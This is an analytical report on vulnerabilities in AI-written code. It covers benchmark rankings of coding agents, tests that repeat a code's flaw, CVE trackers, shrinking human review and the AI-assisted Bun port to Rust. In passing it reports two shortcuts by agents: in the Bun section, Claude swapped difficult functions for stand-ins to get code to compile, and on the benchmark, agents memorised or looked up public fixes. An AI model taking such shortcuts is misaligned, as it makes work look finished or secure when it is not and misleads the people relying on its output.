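Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* publicly ranks newer agents on SusVibes. The company sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from poor results, but its figures show a clear improvement during 2026. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports the benchmark's latest runs.

| Agent and model | Run | Worked | Worked and was secure | Share of working code that was insecure |
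|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 differ from the ones above partly because Endor Labs uses an earlier, 200-task version of the benchmark and leaves out some tasks whose security tests were too strict. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* gives the researchers' original result on that version as 61% working and 10.5% secure. Differences of a few points between models may therefore mean little.

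Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote working code equally often, but GPT-5.5 wrote secure code about twice as often, so a model that can make a feature work won't necessarily make it handle hostile input safely. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5 on security only because more of its code worked. More than half of each model's working solutions still contained the vulnerability.

The repairs to these old vulnerabilities are public, so they may be in a model's training data. Compagna counts a solution as a failure if there is evidence that the agent memorized the repair or looked it up. This lowered the security score of Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4% and that of Fable 5.1 from 41.3% to 37.4%. Some memorized solutions may not have been detected.

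Fable 5.1 alone wrote secure solutions to two tasks that resemble the older flaws. One came from Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts. When a program rebuilt a list from its own contents, the original code stored the new length before copying the data. Later checks relied on a length that was not yet correct, so the program could read or write past the real contents. Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code for about 90 steps, then wrote code that copied the data before storing the length.

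The other task came from html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous markup from text before it appears on a web page. The library checked the text before converting unusual characters, such as extra-wide ones, to their ordinary forms, so harmless-looking text could become markup after the check. Log4j had a similar fault in the order of its steps. Fable 5.1's code converted the characters before the check. None of the other combinations in the ranking produced secure code for either task.

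### Unneeded code and unsafe defaults

OpenSSL's heartbeats and Log4j's message lookups were on by default, although few people wanted them. It is hard to tell whether coding agents add more such features than people do, because the available measurements are indirect.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) describes research by He and colleagues on 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up temporarily, but code complexity and static analysis warnings rose and stayed higher. Complex code can hide flaws from static analysis tools, as it did in OpenSSL. But the added complexity doesn't prove that the projects added unneeded features, since adding useful features quickly also makes code more complex.

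Xia and Miller studied 182 open-source projects and found that changes by AI agents introduced more vulnerable dependencies than changes by people. A dependency is outside code that a program uses, such as Log4j. The study's scanner compared dependencies with a list of published vulnerabilities, so a scanner like it could not have detected Log4Shell before it was published in December 2021. A new dependency can also bring in unknown flaws and unneeded features.

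Agents can also accept a default without noticing its effect on security. One SusVibes task concerned Home Assistant, a program for controlling home devices. Its original developers had published the error log through a part of the web server that required no login, so anyone on the network could read it. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 found this problem while reading the server's code and added a login requirement. It was the only model in the ranking to solve this task securely. An ordinary test that fetched the log would have passed with or without the login requirement.

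### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

A developer can ask the same model to write a feature and then its tests. If the model reads the finished code first, it may treat a mistake in that code as the intended behaviour. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a test requiring "false" when given a faulty program and one requiring "true" when given the correct program.

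*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measures how common this is. A useful test fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one, while a misguided test does the opposite. When models saw the faulty program, only 2.98% of their tests were useful, about 104 of roughly 3,500 per model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, wrote more misguided tests from faulty code and more useful ones from repaired code. They may have followed the code they were given more closely.

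*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) summarises other experiments, in which the fault detection rate of model-written tests fell from 25% to about 14% when the models worked from code that already contained the fault. The models still had more potential to find faults than EvoSuite, an older automatic test generator.

These studies did not count negative tests, so they don't show directly whether models neglect bad input, but they do show how a test can protect a flaw. A model asked to write tests for Log4j's message lookups could easily have written the same test the developers did, which required the lookup to work.

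Developers often judge new tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they run. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* points out that a test with the wrong expected result can do well on both measures, because it runs the faulty code and passes.

One remedy is to have the model write the expected results from a description, without seeing the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five models on ten real bugs in a Java library. The expected results agreed more with the written requirements than with the program's behaviour. But the researchers had written each requirement after comparing the faulty and repaired code, so it described the behaviour that the bug had broken. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) uses a similar method, and also starts from inputs on which the faulty and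 correct programs are known to differ. A developer who doesn't yet know about a bug wouldn't know which behaviour to describe or which inputs to test.

A model writing tests from the heartbeat standard might have caught Heartbleed, because it could have turned the standard's rule about false lengths into a negative test. Bash had no written rule about text after a function's closing brace, and Log4j's developers wanted lookups in messages to work, so tests based on the developers' intentions would have missed both flaws.

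### A message handler that passes its tests

A small invented example shows how code and tests can share a misunderstanding. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that receives a message and returns its content. The first byte of the message states the length of the content. To save time, the function should reuse the same piece of memory for every message. The model writes this Python code:

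```
buffer = bytearray(1024)

def handle(message):
    buffer[:len(message)] = message
    length = buffer[0]
    return bytes(buffer[1:1 + length])
```

The function copies the message into the buffer, reads the stated length and returns that many bytes. The developer then asks for tests, and the model writes two:

```
assert handle(bytes([5]) + b"hello") == b"hello"
assert handle(bytes([2]) + b"hi") == b"hi"
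```

Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. But the developer never mentioned false lengths, and the model assumed in both the code and the tests that the stated length was true. A negative test drops that assumption:

```
handle(bytes([6]) + b"secret")
assert handle(bytes([6]) + b"a") is None
```

The second message has one byte of content but claims to have six. The function should reject it and return nothing, which Python calls `None`. Instead it returns `aecret`: the letter "a" followed by five letters left over from the previous message. The test fails and exposes the flaw. The repair is a comparison between the two lengths, placed just before the last line of the function:

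```
if 1 + length > len(message):
    return None
```

A model might also have got the negative test wrong by running the faulty function on the false message and recording the output, `aecret`, as the correct result. That test would pass until someone repaired the function. It would then fail, which might lead a hurried developer to undo the repair.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

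Benchmarks use chosen tasks, so researchers have also searched published vulnerabilities for ones linked to AI-written code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 CVEs linked to AI tools between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rates 43 of them critical or high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 such CVEs for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March.

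The tracker starts from a vulnerability's fix and searches the project's version history for the change that introduced the flawed lines. It then checks the record of that change for signs of an AI tool, such as the co-author credit or recognisable email address that some tools leave. According to Vibe Security Radar, the tracker can recognise 40 tools. A language model then judges whether the change really caused the vulnerability.

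This method misses many cases. A developer who copies code from a chat window usually leaves no sign that a model wrote it. The method also can't cover private code or flaws without a public repair. Only 24% of the 46,831 security notices that the tracker scanned had a public repair. The method may also have trouble with flaws like Heartbleed, where the repair mainly added a missing check. No old line contained the mistake, so the search has to rely on the lines around the added check.

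The tracker can also wrongly attribute a flaw to AI, since the model that identifies the cause can make mistakes. A signature shows that a tool was used in a change, but not how much of the code it wrote. The magazine's description of the flaws as "the direct result of AI-generated code" is therefore stronger than the method supports.

The monthly counts also don't show that AI-written code is becoming less safe, because they would rise if developers used the tools more, if more tools labelled their code or if researchers examined more of it. A few projects can also have a large effect on the counts. Of the ten recent entries on the tracker's front page, five concern OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents.

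Those entries are more useful as examples of the mistakes that reach real users. One version of OpenClaw let an administrator restrict a chat channel to a list of approved people, but let everyone in if the list was empty. Another version checked the sender's display name against the approved list, so a stranger could pass as an approved person by changing their display name. In a third case, OpenClaw used outside text to build a file's location, which let an attacker write files in the wrong place. All three involve an unsafe default or misplaced trust in input.

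### Comparisons with human code

None of this shows that people would have done better. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared changes that human programmers and five coding agents proposed to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. He searched 8,933 of these changes for eight kinds of risky code, such as passwords written into the program, and found at least one kind in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the programmers'.

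The agents also differed widely. For Claude Code the share was 9.5%, about twice the human figure, but its median change was 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% from people and 14.5% from Devin, another agent. Kraishan notes that developers may have given agents simple, well-defined tasks, which would make the agents look better.

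His search is also a weak test for the three flaws, because it looked for suspicious text in the lines that a change added, so it could find a password but not a missing length check. The most relevant pattern it looked for was code that runs a piece of text as a command, which is roughly what bash did with its variables. That pattern appeared in 0.2% of the agents' changes and 0.8% of the human ones.

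Xia and Miller's results were less favourable to agents. They followed changes from May 2025 to May 2026 and used scanners with broader rules. Developers modified or removed agents' code about as often as human code overall, but the rate of corrections was 46% higher for agents. Agents also introduced more security weaknesses.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and projects, and a change can avoid Kraishan's eight patterns but still need correcting later. Xia and Miller's result is more relevant to missing checks, because corrections can reveal mistakes that a search for particular words cannot find. But most corrections fix ordinary bugs, so they are weaker evidence about vulnerabilities.

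### What memory-safe languages prevent

A programmer can also avoid some mistakes by choosing a different language. OpenSSL and bash are written in C, which lets a program read past the end of a buffer. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python, Go and Rust normally prevent this. An agent that writes in one of them is unlikely to produce a buffer over-read, even if it forgets to check a length.

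This would have stopped the worst of Heartbleed, but perhaps not the smaller leaks of old data left in OpenSSL's buffer for incoming records. The Python function above leaks part of an earlier message in this way, even though Python is memory-safe.

Shellshock and Log4Shell did not depend on memory errors. Bash would still have run an attacker's commands if its developers had written the same design in Rust, and Log4j was already written in Java, another memory-safe language.

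Nine of the ten recent entries on Georgia Tech SSLab's front page involve code in TypeScript, JavaScript or Go, languages that normally prevent buffer over-reads. Much new code may therefore be safe from flaws like Heartbleed. But the entries show that flaws based on misplaced trust still occur in these languages.

### Code that is too young to show a long delay

The studies above measure how often AI-written code contains certain flaws. They can't show how long such flaws last, because code merged in 2025 is too new to have hidden one for eight years, let alone 25. OpenClaw's empty-list flaw, for instance, affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. If the version numbers are dates, the flaw had been hidden for about a month at most when the tracker listed it in March. The tracker lists only flaws that have been found, so it omits any that will stay hidden for years.

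If vulnerabilities in AI-written code follow the exponential pattern for human-written code, with its average lifetime of 1,501 days, the 90 days for which Kraishan followed each change were long enough to find about 6% of them. Xia and Miller's 13 months were long enough to find about 23% of those in the oldest code they studied, and a smaller share of those in newer code. By early October 2026, people would have found about 30% of the vulnerabilities introduced on 1 May 2025. The true figures could be higher if language models are now finding flaws faster than people used to, or lower if fewer people read the code.

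Better statistics alone cannot solve this. Xia and Miller could allow for lines that nobody had changed by the end of their study because they knew how many there were, but nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities remain. If researchers find half as many vulnerabilities in AI-written code as they expected, the code may contain half as many, or it may contain the usual number but they take twice as long to find. Both would produce almost the same number of discoveries over the first few months.

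## Who reads and maintains AI-written code?

How long flaws in AI-written code stay hidden depends partly on whether anyone reads it, and there is already a lot of it. In April 2026, Google said that 75% of its new code was AI-generated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% of merged code for May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Both companies sell AI coding tools and reported these figures themselves. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%. Shares elsewhere were lower, at least until recently. Fortune (2026) reports about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and cites a study that found about 29% for Python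 functions on GitHub in the United States.

These percentages don't measure how much of the code a person read. A line counts as AI-written whether an engineer studied it carefully or approved it without reading it.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on who reads AI-written code comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The data cover 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge into its code or reject. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number merged per engineer.

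By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise in output | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
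| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully and had nothing to add, but they are unlikely to have found twice as much time for careful reading.

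Human reviewers did not give AI-written changes less attention than others. In a comparison of pull requests from the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size, AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. Human review became thinner across the company because there was more code of every kind to review.

### What a flat revert rate can show

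The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. It would probably have risen if thinner review had let through many more faulty changes. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-authored code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects.

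OpenSSL's heartbeat code would have looked like a success on both measures, because the project merged it and did not revert it before the disclosure. The second measure would also have missed the code's padding error, which people did notice, because Henson merged the correction 58 days after the original code and the study covered only the first 14 days.

A revert rate can also stay flat while the number of reverts rises. At the company's usage level in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown an estimated 1.4 times, while all pull requests had grown 1.8 times. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) adds that signs of trouble such as reverts can come from a redesign rather than a defect. The flat rate is therefore fair evidence that the new code mostly worked in ordinary use, but it provides almost no evidence about flaws that only an attacker would trigger.

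### How people handle pull requests from agents

Public projects leave more detailed records, although these are also easy to misread. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents wrote for popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from AI tools. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

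In projects with both kinds of pull request, a person took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human ones, which suggests that any neglect is not specific to AI-written code. The comments people wrote differed more. About 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human work. The sample also leans heavily on OpenAI's Codex. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex in it and only 459 from Claude Code.

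Many projects merge agents' work quickly. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Among all merged agent pull requests, those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Neither figure measures reading time, because a developer may have read the agent's code before opening the pull request, and a change that took two hours may have spent most of that time waiting. The records also don't show whether a person or a bot merged each pull request.

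It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged an average of 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of humans' without human review. Independent review has become more common if the agent counts as the author and the person who prompted it as a reviewer. It has become much rarer if the agent is only a tool, because that person is then checking their own work. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, asked two engineers privately whether they read every changed line, because the records could not show it.

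Some comparisons find that agents' pull requests get less scrutiny. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) looked at pull requests that changed both a program and the systems that run it. Among contributors without special privileges, 82.7% of human pull requests got an outside review, compared with 63.6% of those from agents. Projects that merged an agent's change silently typically did so in about half an hour.

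For changes meant to make programs faster, however, maintainers were more cautious with agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that among pull requests nobody else had approved, projects merged 61% of those from humans but only 12% of those from agents. In crewAI, a project for building AI agents, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines. An AI reviewer commented, but nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and the project merged the change within 14 minutes.

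Review comments give some idea of what reviewers look for. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests. Of these, 38.5% concerned features and logic, another 36% concerned restructuring, documentation or style, and 2.9% concerned security.

Many changes have little to do with security, and the model may have classified a comment about a missing length check as logic, so the low figure does not prove that reviewers ignored security. The sample may also include comments from bots. Security concerns seem to have affected whether pull requests were accepted, since security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of accepted ones.

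### A million lines in eleven days

Some projects now merge more code than anyone could read in the time available. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate the program from the language Zig into the memory-safe language Rust. The account is not independent, because Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

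The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. At the peak of the port, one engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude working on it. After 11 days Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night, to read them all in that time.

The team did much of the checking with Bun's existing tests, which could run on both the old and new versions because they were written in TypeScript. On one Linux system, the tests made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and he made sure the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

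Sumner mostly checked the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, then read the resulting guide. During the port he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, such as when Claude replaced difficult functions with stand-ins to get code to compile. He also compared "a lot of the code" with the original, but didn't say how much. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every change.

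All these checks missed 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, which the team has since fixed. One arose because the code that updated a list of files was inside a debugging check. Zig always ran that code, but Rust removes such checks and everything inside them from the release version that users get, so the feature worked only in the developers' debug version.

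Another involved an old indexing error at the end of an array in Bun's list of long file names. Claude copied the error into Rust and also left in place a temporary value that cut the list's capacity from about 8.4 million names to 270,272. Large projects reached the new limit, which triggered the error. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of the array.

Reviewers comparing the two versions would have found the same error in both and judged the translation correct, much as Log4j's own test accepted message lookups.

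The team did some of the security checking only after the merge. It ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing every parser around the clock, in addition to the parts of the program it already fuzzed. This work led to about 15 more pull requests, all reviewed by people. By 17 June, five weeks after the merge, Claude Code was using the Rust version, though Bun had not yet made it a regular release. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code was using it by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy.

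Sumner also reports benefits from the port, including 128 bugs fixed since the last Zig version. But the port was an unusually favourable case for merging code that nobody had fully read, because the new code could be checked against the old program and its tests. A team that asks an agent for a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and often no tests except those the agent writes.

### Explaining the code years later

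People could trace the origins of Log4Shell through Log4j's public records. But if a developer asks an AI agent for a feature and nobody saves the conversation, there may be no record of why the code exists.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that AI-written pull requests undermine a basic assumption of code review, that an identifiable person can understand, explain and maintain each change. Most of the 239 practitioners in its survey said they trusted such requests less at first. They gave more weight to the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, but reported checking the code in much the same ways. The survey relies on self-reports, so it cannot show whether they check as carefully as before.

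Developers can also lose track of work they supervise themselves. One employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and he realises he no longer knows what he has been doing. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI tools weaken developers' understanding of their code. But they also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later changed code written with AI help did not find it harder to work with.

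The Bun port shows that a team can limit the loss. Sumner had Claude keep the structure of the Zig code so that developers who knew the old version could follow the new one, and the translation guide recorded many of the decisions. Both measures required someone to think about maintenance before the agents started writing.

Knowing why a feature exists matters more for deciding whether to remove it than for finding its flaws. Ramey knew why bash exported functions, but that wasn't enough to reveal the danger. Log4j's team kept message lookups for years because they assumed someone used them. A maintainer who doesn't know who wanted an AI-written feature will have the same reason to keep it.

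### More reports for volunteers to check

A company can pay for automated review when its engineers fall behind, but a volunteer project has to find time to review contributions or turn them away. He et al. cite evidence that AI-assisted programming leaves more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

Volunteers also have to check bug reports, which anyone can now produce in minutes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had offered rewards for reporting security flaws since 2019. Earlier, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Language models had written many of the reports, which plausibly described problems that did not exist, and several people had to spend time refuting each one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped the rewards at the end of January 2026.

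The cash reward may also have contributed to the fall, since rewards attract poor reports of every kind, whether or not people use AI tools to write them. Log4j's bounty had a similar yield. Some AI-assisted reports helped curl a great deal. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes.

False reports make hidden flaws harder to find mainly by taking up maintainers' attention. Disproving a report of a buffer over-read that doesn't exist leaves a maintainer less time to review old code, and a maintainer who has read twenty false reports in a row may dismiss a real one.

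### Can AI reviewers replace human readers?

Developers already rely on AI to review much of this code. Selvanayagam (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 248,641 AI-written pull requests that received at least one AI review. In about 45,000 cases, one identifiable AI product wrote the code and a different one reviewed it, typically within 1.2 minutes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that about 85 to 87% of the review conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first review.

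At Anthropic, Claude now reviews every proposed code change before it can merge. The company ran the tool on past changes and concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs. The figure is a weak guide to how the tool would handle a flaw like Log4Shell, because it covers only bugs that caused failures somebody noticed, and the company doesn't report how many false warnings the tool gave.

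The reviewers in the Bun port also caught serious mistakes. In one case, the new code passed memory to another library to close, then freed it while the library still needed it. The library would later have freed it again. The code still compiled. To stop the reviewer from accepting the writer's reasoning, Sumner gave it only the changed lines and told it to assume the code was wrong.

This protects against one kind of error but exposes the project to another. Ko's patch for Log4j, for instance, looked harmless on its own. An AI reviewer also needs the surrounding code to catch a flaw that arises from two changes made years apart.

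Separate reviewers also help less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each overlook one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer overlooks exactly the flaws the writer did, one flaw in ten still gets past both.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make unrelated mistakes. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each on a million inputs. The versions rarely failed, but they failed together far more often than would be expected by chance, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult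 parts of the problem.

Two copies of one language model probably have more in common than two students do, because they share all their training. There is little direct evidence on this for code review, but there is some for reviews of scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for an AI and a human and 3.4% for two humans.

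The result suggests that adding a second AI reviewer to the first helps less than adding a human, while adding an AI reviewer to a human one helps almost as much as adding another person. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. However, they were reviewing papers rather than code, and reviewers who repeat each other's criticisms don't necessarily miss the same errors.

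People share blind spots too. Seggelmann and Henson both overlooked the missing length check. People also review only the code they get round to reading, whereas a machine can read every line. Nobody is known to have read every line of OpenSSL, bash or Log4j with security in mind.

A mediocre reviewer that checks most changes could find more flaws than a better one that checks few. Suppose human reviewers catch half the flaws in the changes they comment on and none elsewhere. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where people commented on 21% of changes, they would catch about 10% of all flaws. An AI reviewer that caught a third of the flaws in the 84% of changes it checked would catch 28%. Both detection rates are guesses, but the example shows how much coverage matters. Dropping human review altogether could still let more flaws through, because some of that 10% might be flaws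 the AI reviewer always misses.

A machine can also reread old code whenever people learn of a new kind of attack. After the Black Hat talk in 2016, a company could have used today's tools to search all its software for places where untrusted input reached JNDI. The search would have had to cover the libraries it used as well as its own code, because the dangerous step was inside Log4j.
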